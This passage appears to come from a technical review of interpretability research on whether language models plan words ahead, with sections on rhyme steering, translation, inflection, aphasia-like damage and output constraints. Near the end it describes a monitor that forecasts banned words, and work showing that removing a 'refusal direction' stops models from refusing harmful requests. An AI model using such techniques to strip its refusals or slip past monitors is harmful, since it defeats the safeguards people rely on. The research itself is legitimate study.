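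The researchers found no such evidence for backward planning. If a model adapts its line to the new rhyme, the words it writes under steering should make that rhyme more likely. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then had the model complete both while still steering it toward the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each. When they stopped steering but kept the words written under steering, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time.

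The words in the middle still changed. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original line sooner than lines sampled with some randomness but no steering. Multiplying features by seven is a large disturbance, and it may have altered the wording without making it suit the new ending. A change in the middle words alone is therefore weak evidence of backward planning, and one also has to check whether the new words suit the new ending.

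A minority of the 14B model's couplets did involve features for a particular word, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model finished writing "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features of this kind in fragments of children's stories, where nothing has to rhyme. Strengthening a "night" feature changed a story in which a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it" so that she "saw a cat in the night", and strengthening a "dream" feature produced phrases such as "recurring dream". These features must represent a word or a concept, because features for a sound would not have changed the stories in this way.

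The researchers counted a result as a full success if the text contained the word, remained coherent, and changed before the word to suit it. Even in the 14B model, only 10 percent of outputs met all three conditions. The third condition was fairly lenient. "Recurring" does prepare the reader for "dream", but the "in the" before "night" would fit "garden" just as well.

### Steering toward a family and toward a word

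Maar and colleagues tested couplets in the same 23 open models they had tested on articles. They chose 10 rhyme families, including "-ing", "-oat" and "-ight", and used 85 first lines per family to build their steering vectors and 20 to test them. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In nearly all of them, the rhyme they steered toward appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. It appeared much less often only in the models that were worst at rhyming.

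The researchers measured backward planning by deleting the last word of each finished second line and having the model complete the line without seeing the first. For example, a line written to rhyme with "brick" might be "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model still tends to choose an "-ick" word after "enduring every", the rest of the line must lead toward that sound. All 23 models chose the intended rhyme family more often than chance, and the rates were similar for lines written under steering.

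In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads appear to account for most of the effect of steering. Both attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues examined four places where steering changed the next word. They ran the model without steering and replaced only these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. This reproduced between 59 and 93 percent of steering's effect on the model's choice of word.

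At one of these places, after "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model continues with "every trick", while steering toward "-ain" makes it prefer "sun and rain". The rhyme sound alone gives no reason to write "sun", which helps only if the model is going to write "rain". So the model had probably gone from a rhyme family to a particular word or phrase two words before it needed the rhyme. The heads carry the information about the rhyme, and later layers turn it into specific predictions.

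The plan seems to have been much less specific at the line break. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. When they used this feature to steer the model on a couplet whose first line ends in "weep", 832 of 1,000 second lines ended in the "-ight" sound. The sample lines end in "night", "bright", "light" and "might".

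Every sample from one prompt starts from identical activations at the line break, because the random choices between tokens come later. If the samples end in different words, those activations can't have determined the exact word, though they may have made some words more likely. Before steering, all five sample lines for the same prompt ended in "keep". The model may have planned that word, but the samples could also agree because few other words rhyme with "weep" and suit a poem about hidden sorrow.

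In the most direct test of a planned word, reported in an appendix, Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models toward either "night" or "light" at the line break. Since these words rhyme, the difference between their average activations should contain little information about sound. For each word, the researchers had Claude write 20 first lines that strongly suggested it, and kept only those for which the model produced the intended word at least 80 percent of the time. They then steered each model as it completed a line ending in "tight".

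This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B, less than the researchers achieved with whole rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger. The comparison supports the view that, at the line break, these two models plan a rhyme family more strongly than a specific word.

However, the experiment was small. Only a handful of first lines passed the filter, and the researchers report results for a single test line. The small number of first lines may not be the main problem, since the most capable models needed only a few lines, or even one pair, to produce a good vector for a rhyme family. The lines' topics are a more serious problem, because lines that suggest "night" are presumably about darkness and lines that suggest "light" about lamps or the sun. The vector could therefore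 have changed the topic, and the topic could have changed the word. Measuring each word's share of all "-ight" endings, as the earlier specificity measure does, would separate a change of word from a change of rhyme, but it wouldn't remove the influence of the topic.

### Where the plan sits

Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning site was the line break, but most open models seem to have theirs one step earlier, at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui tested this with five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear" or "dark" and "night". They copied activations from one first line into the other and counted how often the couplet's ending changed to rhyme with the line the activations came from. The table gives the percentages for some of their models when they replaced the activations in all layers at one position, with 100 samples per figure.

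| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

The words in each pair are close in meaning, so the patches mainly changed the sound. When Ma and Rui replaced "fright" with "fear", for example, a model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". Like most couplet experiments, this one measured only whether the line had the new rhyme, so it does not show whether the model had chosen "appear" at the site of the patch.

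The high figures for the last word are also weaker evidence than they seem, because replacing every activation at "fright" with those at "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, and any model that rhymes would respond to that. The line break is a better test because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have computed or copied any information about the rhyme that it represents there.

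In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced this copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ran the model with only the last word's activations replaced, saved the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted them into a normal run. The rhyme changed 57 percent of the time, close to the 63 percent they got by replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Patching only the one, two or three heads that attended most to the last word had almost no effect. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but steering vectors tested on many more lines showed the same shift around layer 30.

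Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't rely only on the line break for the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the line break, the model still planned well using the last word. It also managed with the line break alone, and failed only when both were blocked. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. So size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break this way, since Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than either Gemma model and doesn't.

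Jacopin tried to replicate the "rabbit" experiment in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth begins "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" and added a feature for "around" at each position in turn. Intervening at the last position raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46 percent, but intervening at other positions barely changed it.

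The first version of the paper, from April 2026, called this position the planning site. According to a July correction, the position is the final token of the prompt, whereas the planning site in Claude is the line break, and changes at the line break have no effect in these two models. In the "around" prompt, the only word left to write is the rhyme, so the intervention changes the next word and there is nothing to plan for. The experiment shows that a feature for a single word can control a rhyme at the moment the model writes it, which we would also expect if the model were improvising.

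### The same couplet without a plan

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B the same line about the carrot. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The rhyme is as good as Claude's, but "crunchy" describes the carrot and does not prepare for "habit".

The researchers searched every step of the line and found no features that promoted a later word and, when suppressed, both removed that word and changed the words leading up to it. Among the roughly 26,000 active features that accounted for most of the model's prediction of "habit", one group responded to sounds such as "et" and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". Features for "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. Apparently the sound and the idea of compulsion each made "habit" more likely, and together they were enough to select it once the model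 reached the end of the line.

Their test could have missed a plan because it covers only features found in the outputs of the multi-layer perceptrons and requires that suppressing a planned word change the next token. If a model had planned "habit" all along but would have started with "A tasty treat" even with "habit" suppressed, the test would not detect the plan. But little in the line itself suggests such a plan.

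The same model does plan when it writes code. The researchers could classify 24 of 60 short programming tasks that it solved, and found planning in 13 and only improvisation in 11. In one task, the model had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which in Python requires the index 1. A feature promoting "1" was active eight tokens before that number, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead and leave out the sorting rule. The model seems to have planned a particular symbol here, perhaps because code often allows only one.

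The base version of the model sometimes had two plans at once. For a formula that needed "2", it also planned a minus sign, which it wrote instead, giving a wrong answer. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. As with "rabbit" and "habit", two candidates were active early and only one appeared in the text.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is between studies of different models. Both studies of Gemma 2 2B found that features for the rhyming word mattered only at the last step. Both studies that intervened at the line break in Gemma-3-27B could change the rhyme. In Qwen-3, three research groups could change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, and the two that also tried the line break had little or no success there. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only one of these models in which features for particular words at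 the line break have been shown to shape the whole line.

The method also affects whether a plan looks like a sound or a word. Maar and colleagues built each vector by averaging over lines that end in many different words from one rhyme family. When too many lines ended in the same word, they replaced those lines, because a balanced set gave better results. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one word, so a successful vector shows that the model uses the rhyme family but doesn't rule out that it has also planned a particular word. The much larger feature dictionary used for Claude makes individual words easier to find.

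Jacopin's results illustrate how much the position matters. Six methods that don't use a dictionary of this kind, including averaged vectors, failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and Jacopin first concluded that such methods can't detect planning. But Maar and colleagues redirected the rhyme with averaged vectors in models as small as 1 billion parameters. They applied the vectors at the end of the first line, while Jacopin applied them at the end of the prompt, where the model may already have read the rhyme from the earlier word.

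The largest remaining conflict concerns backward planning in Qwen-3. Maar and colleagues found it in every model, and Hanna and Ameisen found almost none. They tested the second line under different conditions. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight bias toward the right sound would raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, so the words in between had to add to an effect that was already strong.

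Both results would make sense if these models prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words. A line that ends "day and the" will usually continue with "night", with or without the first line. This would count as backward planning in the test by Maar and colleagues, though it requires a plan only two or three words long. The "night" features in Qwen-3 and the choice of "sun" in Gemma 2 9B both fit this pattern, in which a sound is available from the start and a word only near the end.

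Larger models may settle on the word sooner. In Gemma-3-27B, steering toward "-ight" changed the preferred next word in one couplet as soon as the model had written "Now" at the start of the line. Claude Opus 4.6 also plans "rabbit" ahead of time in the example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, but the edits described earlier replaced the animal and the rhyme together, so they don't show which one the model would keep if it had to choose. Suppressing only "rabbit" at the line break would be more informative, because the model could then keep the sound by writing "habit" or the meaning by writing "hare".

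## Translation, inflection and naming errors

In many of the couplet experiments, the sound and meaning of a word changed together, so it was hard to tell which one the model had planned. Other tasks separate sound from meaning. Translation can show whether a model represents a meaning separately from its wording, because "book" and "libro" have the same meaning but different forms. Inflection can show whether it represents a word separately from its form, because "walk" and "walked" are forms of one word. Naming errors also help, because a damaged system may keep a meaning but lose the word for it.

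All of this evidence depends on dissociation, in which one property changes or fails while another stays intact, so the two must be at least partly separate. Suppose some damage stops a model from translating but not from copying. This is weak evidence that the two depend on different parts, because translation may just be harder. But if other damage stops the model from copying but not from translating, difficulty can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation, though even that doesn't show which process comes first.

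Most of this research concerns the next word a model will write, so it is better evidence of the stages the model goes through across its layers than of what it plans several words ahead.

### From a French word to a Chinese one

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), to translate. They applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle layers, the probability of the English word "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer. English made up about 90 percent of the models' training text, and Chinese 0.13 percent.

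The model might translate into English first and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that the middle layers represent a concept that is closer to English words than to words in other languages. "Flower" could be only the nearest name for that concept, like "orange" in the earlier citrus example.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether a language model represents concept and language separately. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the activations at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

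| Layer copied | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle row, the language has changed but the concept has not. To change the concept and keep the language, the researchers copied activations at the word being translated instead of at the last token. The model then wrote "book" in Chinese.

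These results don't rule out a model that has a separate procedure for every pair of languages, such as one from German to Chinese. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the activations for one concept over prompts in five input languages. If the activation for the German word "Buch" is a sum of two parts,

*z*(Buch) = *z*(BOOK) + *z*(German)

then averaging over languages leaves the first part intact and blurs only the second. If the concept and the language are inseparable, the average should be a muddle that the model can't translate. In fact, the average made the correct Chinese word more likely than a single language did. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages brought no such gain. Several other models showed the same improvement, including one with 70 billion parameters, and the models could also write a definition of the concept from the average.

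These tests used simple words and did not include concepts that only one language has a word for, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

Activations can carry some meaning between separate models. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* describes inserting activations from a model trained on one language into a model trained on another. The second model's predictions shifted in ways that fit the meaning, most strongly when the activations came from early and middle layers. So at least some of the overlap doesn't require training one model on both languages.

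### Separate parts for meaning, language and exact wording

Later work found parts of the model that carry each kind of information. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified two sets of attention heads that help a model repeat something from earlier in the text. Token heads attend to the next token and copy it. Concept heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, where its meaning tends to be available, and copy the word as a unit. The researchers disabled each set in Llama-2-7B by replacing its outputs with their averages on unrelated text.

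| Heads disabled | Copying random tokens | Copying English words | Translations, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Intact | Intact |
| Concept heads | Intact | Intact | Much worse |

This is a double dissociation between exact wording and meaning. The model can still copy English words after either kind of damage because it can use either route. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, one of the four models, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

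The researchers also disabled 32 token heads in each model and asked it to copy whole passages. Llama-2-7B turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop more compactly. Both models reproduced most of the content but not the exact tokens.

Feucht and colleagues then changed the concept and the language separately. They took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and copied them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote "child" in Chinese. Other heads, called function-vector heads, carry information about which task to perform. When they copied the outputs of these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

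The search for concept heads also gives some evidence of planning across positions. Llama-2-7B splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers looked for heads whose output just before "w" made "ax" more likely as the token after "w", so these heads carry information about a token two steps ahead. But both tokens belong to the same word, and that word was already in the prompt.

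Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They divided the computation into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language, and changed one at a time. When they replaced the opposite features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the features that detect the language changed only the language of the answer.

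The parts combine imperfectly. The researchers had to apply the synonym features at six times their usual strength. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were among the important features for all three. English also has an advantage, because the shared features for "large" tend to promote the English word directly, while other languages depend more on their own language-specific features.

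Sentences are a harder case than single words because they have many possible translations. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues therefore studied whole sentences in *Translation Heads* (2026), translating between English and ten other languages. They gave the models five example translations and corrupted them in one of two ways. Putting the translations in a mixture of languages hid which language to write in. Replacing them with unrelated sentences in the correct language hid that the output should mean the same as the input. The researchers then tested which attention heads could restore the correct next token in each case.

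Fewer than 1 percent of the heads mattered much for either function, and they were mostly different heads. For the top 5 percent of heads for each function, the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one was 0.13. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 23 percent of their members. Chance would give only 5 percent, so the two functions are not completely separate.

The researchers also gave a model a sentence with no instructions or examples and added the average outputs of about 1 percent of the heads of each kind. The model translated about as well as it did with instructions. However, they added these outputs at every token the model generated, so the experiment shows that a model can combine a meaning and a language throughout a sentence, but not that it chose any of the wording in advance.

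### Does the language come before the concept?

In the experiment by Dumas and colleagues, the output language reached the last token a few layers before the concept did. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, examined the order more closely in three newer models. They chose sentences that a model translated well between one pair of languages and badly between another, and copied the activations at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they copied activations from a successful translation of a different sentence, because anything that this also transfers can't be the content of the original sentence.

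In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying from layer 15 or 16 made many outputs switch to English when the successful prompt had asked for English. At layer 16, the right sentence and the wrong one each raised the output's score for closeness to the correct English translation by 28.5 points out of 100. At layer 17, the right sentence raised it by 36.1 points and the wrong one by 31.8.

A four-choice reading test showed the change more clearly. The researchers used questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying from the correct version gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17, while the control stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The table shows how far through each model's layers the changes began, as a percentage.

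| What the copied activations begin to change | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 47 | 56 | 41 |
| Content of the sentence | 50 | 59 | 44 |
| Choice between two closely related languages | 71 | 88 | 75 |

The result in the last row is the least certain. It comes from two pairs of languages, Ukrainian with Russian and Swedish with Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian), and in Gemma, copying activations changed the language in at most 12 percent of these cases. The model may store much of this information at other tokens, which the researchers did not change. They describe the first row as an English default, but they copied activations from prompts that specified English, so the activations may simply have encoded that instruction.

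The order in which the output language and the concept appear at the last token also may not be the order in which the model computed them. In a translation prompt, the examples show the output language before the word to be translated appears. The concept then has to move from that word to the last token. Dumas and colleagues could change the concept by intervening at the word up to layer 15, just before the concept appeared at the last token. They also mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the opposite order. As with the rhyme sounds in couplets, the order seems to depend partly on what the prompt supplies first.

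The late choice of language could still affect planning. A model can use a noun's gender to choose an article only if it represents the noun in the right language early enough for later layers to use it. If it represents a Spanish noun only in the last quarter of the layers, it has few layers left to choose between "el" and "la". This might explain why Qwen-3 had English-word features on Spanish prompts and often chose the wrong article, although the experiments on articles didn't test this explanation.

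### Inflection and the identity of a word

Translation lets researchers study a concept separately from the word for it, and inflection lets them study a word separately from its grammatical form. *Model Internal Sleuthing* used probes on words already in the text, and they identified inflection accurately at every layer but the word itself less accurately in deeper layers. The study covered 25 models and six languages, and the size of this drop varied widely. In Turkish, accuracy for the word's identity fell from 0.95 to 0.25, while in Russian and Chinese it stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 in later layers.

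One might conclude that models begin with a word and its inflection and gradually discard the word. A control in the same study makes this doubtful. The researchers gave every word form a random label, trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and compared the results:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the word's identity, meaning that the identity probe did about as well on random labels as on the real ones. The real labels are the same for "walk" and "walked", while the random labels treat them as unrelated. A probe that does equally well on both has probably learned to recognize each form and remember its label. The high scores in early layers are therefore not evidence for anything like a lemma, which "walk" and "walked" would share.

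The control may also be too strict. If a word appears in only one form in the data, the real and random tasks are the same for that word, so selectivity can't reveal a lemma even if the model represents one. The comparison with inflection isn't quite fair either, because a probe has to distinguish far more words than inflections. The researchers acknowledge that this added difficulty could explain part of the gap.

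There is better evidence that inflection has its own representation. Adding the difference between the average activations for two inflections, such as "-ed" and "-ing", usually changed which one the probe detected. The researchers measured success only with the probe, so this doesn't show that the model would have written the other form. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) identifies features in Llama-3-8B that represent grammatical concepts and are active in several languages, so these features can't belong to any one word's entry. This fits the staged theory fairly well for grammatical number, since in that theory a lemma has a number setting that the speaker fills in separately.

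### Wording that persists

If models moved steadily from wording to meaning, a sentence's exact words should matter less and less in deeper layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that uses similar words to say something else. For "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase might be "The cat was running from the dog" and the distractor "The cat chased the dog". A layer that represents only meaning should place the paraphrase closer to the original than the distractor.

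In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, shared words caused errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Even models trained to compare meanings did poorly when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

The researchers also trained probes to identify the token at each position. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Performance on several tests of meaning also dipped roughly 40 to 60 percent of the way through the models. In these layers, the exact wording becomes harder to recover without the meaning becoming clearer.

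This seems to conflict with the translation results, in which content reached the last token at about the same depth, but the two studies measured different things. Rizwan and colleagues tested how well activations represent text the model has already read, while Qian and Scherrer tested what they contribute to the text it is about to write. The same activations could become less useful for representing earlier text as they become more useful for producing what comes next. Either way, a deeper layer doesn't necessarily represent something more abstract.

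### Naming errors in people and in a damaged model

People with aphasia often have trouble naming pictures, and they make different kinds of mistakes. Dell and his co-workers explain these differences by damage to two sets of connections. Weak connections between meanings and words make a person more likely to say "dog" for "cat". Weak connections between words and sounds produce errors such as "mat", or strings of sounds that aren't words.

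The evidence for this account is partly circular, because researchers built the two steps into the models they used to explain the errors. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore used LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images and was not designed to imitate human naming. They argue that it chooses among words with related meanings but has no step that assembles sounds. If so, the model, when damaged, should make errors of meaning on the same pictures as patients do, but errors of sound should show no such match.

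The researchers used 175 pictures from a standard naming test and records from 88 people with aphasia after a stroke. They damaged the model by adding random noise to the weights in one layer at a time. They varied the layer, the share of units affected, the amount of noise and the random seed, and collected about 37 million naming attempts. A separate program sorted these attempts into categories.

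For each category, they calculated how often patients and the damaged model each gave that type of response to each picture, then correlated the two sets of rates. The examples in the table are invented.

| Response to a picture of a cat | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Related in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Related in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | "pen" | 0.44 |
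| Nonword that resembles the target | "cag" | 0.35 |
| No response | | 0.42 |
| Word related in sound | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Nonword unlike the target | "plone" | 0.08 |

All but the last two correlations differed significantly from zero. Yang and colleagues had predicted these two exceptions because the model has no stage for assembling sounds. They conclude that people choose words and assemble their sounds in two separable stages, and that LLaVA has something like the first stage but not the second.

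The contrast is less sharp than it looks in the table, because a significant correlation and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. The 95 percent intervals overlap, at 0.17 to 0.46 for errors related in meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for words related in sound. A rough calculation that treats the two correlations as independent gives a difference of about two standard errors, which is borderline significant.

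The results barely changed across 50 random seeds, which the researchers take as strong support, but the seeds vary only the noise added to the model. The pictures and the patients were the same each time, so this doesn't show that the contrast would appear with other pictures. The match also depended on which layer was damaged. With damage at layer 19, the correlation for words related in sound reached 0.27, not far below the overall figure for errors of meaning.

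Nonwords that resemble the target are another difficulty. In Dell's account, these errors arise at the sound stage, yet patients and the model produced them on many of the same pictures. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction for this category. They suggest that some pictures are difficult for both, but that patients fail while assembling sounds and the model fails while choosing a word. The same explanation could apply to the other positive correlations. Leaving aside failures to respond, the most common kind of error on a picture was never the same for patients and the model, so the two seem more alike in which pictures are hard for them than in the kinds of error they make.

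### A missing stage or missing knowledge?

Yang and colleagues also claim that even the largest models trained on text don't capture competition between words that sound alike. This is hard to reconcile with the vowel-sound direction that switches models between "a" and "an", or with the rhyme features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that activated two such competitors, "rabbit" and "habit".

Those experiments used other models, so LLaVA might contain less information about sound. But a model can also have information about sounds without a stage that assembles them. If "cat" is a single token, the model can print it without first retrieving its vowel, and damage then has no sequence of sounds to disrupt. The evidence from LLaVA is compatible with the model lacking such a stage, but it doesn't show that the model lacks information about how words sound. Yang and colleagues cite another study of LLaVA,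 which found a group of deep layers where damage favored errors of sound over errors of meaning.

The task may explain much of the difference, since a picture of a cat gives the model no reason to use the sound of the word. One could test this by damaging LLaVA in the same way and having it complete a rhyming line about each picture. If it wrote "mat" for "cat" more often than when naming the picture, sound would be influencing its word choice even without a separate stage for assembling words.

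## What the level of commitment means for predicting and constraining a model

Suppose a shop uses a language model to recommend electric kettles and has told it not to name a brand, such as the invented "Arbel", "Corvane" or "Dunmore". The model has written "For most kitchens, I'd suggest the", and a monitor has to predict from the activations at "the" whether a brand name will follow. How much the model has already decided about what comes next determines what the monitor can predict and what the shop can do to prevent a violation.

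| What the model has settled | Best available forecast | Result of blocking "Arbel" |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Arbel" | "Arbel" comes next | No brand name, if the block removes the plan as well as the word |
| A brand name, but not which one | Some brand comes next | "Corvane" or "Dunmore" |
| The Arbel kettle, but not what to call it | The response will point to that kettle | A description that identifies it |
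| Nothing final, with several candidates active | A probability for each | The other candidates become more likely |

When several candidates are active, the forecast should be a distribution. Suppose the model will write "Arbel" 50 percent of the time, "Corvane" 20 percent, "Dunmore" 10 percent and no brand 20 percent. A monitor that predicts only the likeliest word will be wrong half the time, while one that predicts "a brand" will be right 80 percent of the time. A forecast that gives all four probabilities contains both predictions. No monitor could do better, because the program picks each token at random from the model's distribution, and the activations at "the" are computed before that draw. (If the program always takes the likeliest token, there is no draw, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the monitor.) To check such forecasts, one can collect many cases in which the monitor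 gave a brand a 50 percent probability and see whether the brand appeared in about half of them.

### Banning words at the output

The simplest constraint is a decoding ban, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero just before the program picks one. *The Balloon Effect* (2026), a study of how a model's traits show up in the text it generates under such bans, gives the effect on every allowed token *v* when the text so far is fixed:

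new P(*v*) = P(*v*) / total probability of all allowed tokens

The ratio between the probabilities of any two allowed tokens stays the same. The rows below show the effect of banning "Arbel" in the kettle example, treating each name as one token. The second pair is for a model that was almost certain to write "Arbel".

| | "Arbel" | "Corvane" | "Dunmore" | No brand | Any brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
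| Several candidates | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| After the ban | 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Firm plan for "Arbel" | 98% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| After the ban | 0 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 95% |

Banning a word works less well when the model has planned that exact word than when it has planned only a category. By the time the ban applies, the model has already written a sentence that leads up to a brand name, and the ban only redistributes the little probability that was left. Removing the plan at an earlier position could also change the sentence, as suppressing "rabbit" changed the words before the rhyme. Some models still wrote the intended noun after an experimenter supplied the wrong article, so even an obstacle placed before the planned word doesn't always prevent it.

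*The Balloon Effect* also found that part of what a ban on names removed came back as two- or three-letter fragments of those names, beyond what control models produced under the same ban. A commitment to a meaning alone would not explain this, because a fragment of "Arbel" has nothing to do with kettles. The model may have committed to a spelling, but not to exact tokens, and then approached it through tokens that were still available. But tokens that share a name's opening letters may already have had some probability before the ban, and the formula raises that probability whether or not the model has planned anything.

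### Does the meaning survive?

If a model has settled on a meaning but not its wording, it should be able to convey that meaning when the obvious words are unavailable. The party game Taboo requires this, because players must describe a word without using a list of related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play it in Italian with 194 cards from the board game, and enforced the rules in three ways.

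The first method listed the forbidden words in the prompt. The second banned them during decoding, in two versions. One version banned matching tokens before the model started writing, while the other let the model finish a word, checked its stem and went back if the word was forbidden. The third method steered the model away from features for the forbidden words, without telling it the words. Eight people then tried to guess the target words from the descriptions. The compliance figures below are for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and the guessing figures combine the models tested with each method.

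| Method | Descriptions that followed the rules | Targets that people guessed |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 34.0% | |
| Prompt | 91.2% | 23.4% |
| Decoding ban | 98.5% and 96.4% | 38.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | 31.0% |

People identified more than a third of the targets from descriptions written under a decoding ban, so a model can evidently still convey meaning when some wording is banned. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a ban makes the model paraphrase more precisely, while a model that is only told the rules produces overcautious descriptions that contain too little information.

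The ranking of the methods is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 24 correct guesses out of 63 for the decoding ban and 15 out of 64 for the prompt. That difference is about 1.8 standard errors and could be due to chance. The decoding ban also led one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, to use the target word itself more often, which makes the word easy to guess. With either method, the models' descriptions were poor. When people wrote descriptions with time to think, other people guessed 85 percent of the words.

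The prompt supplies the meaning in this game, so the results show what to expect from a word ban once a model has settled on a meaning, but not that a model settles on one by itself. If a shop bans every brand name, its model may still write "the steel one with the blue handle that won last year's test", and customers will know which kettle that is.

A ban based on spelling can also remove words unrelated to the intended meaning. One card forbade "per la miseria", an exclamation that contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". The stricter version of the decoding ban blocked all 2,171 tokens that began like one of these words, including common prepositions and articles. Such a ban uses a form category to enforce a rule about a semantic one.

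Steering should have avoided this problem because it acts on features instead of spellings. To find a feature for each forbidden word, the researchers had the model read "The forbidden word is …" in Italian and took the feature that responded most strongly to the word. They then pushed the activations at one layer away from the average of these features, but nearly half of the descriptions still broke the rules.

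The model may never have committed to the forbidden words, leaving no plan to remove, but the result also has more ordinary explanations. Averaging several directions weakens each one, and the feature that responds most when a model reads a word may not be the one that helps it write the word. Steering doesn't seem to have removed the underlying concepts either, since the descriptions remained about as easy to guess as those from the other methods.

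### Refusals

A commitment can also concern a whole response. A model that declines a request might begin with "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that", with or without giving a reason. If it commits to refusing before it writes anything, it has fixed the type of action but not the wording.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, recounts that Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because the same direction works across many requests, it can't specify the full text of any particular reply.

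A refusal direction could still specify a few exact words. Many refusals open similarly, and once a model has written "I can't", the rest tends to follow. A direction that only promoted that opening might therefore look like a decision to refuse. Later work makes this explanation less likely by showing that refusals have parts.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect: the model refused more requests, both those it should refuse and those it should not. The researchers explain this with a shared core of refusal features, plus category-specific features that shape the style of the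 refusal. The core would then make the model refuse and the other features would set the style, but the exact words would still be open.

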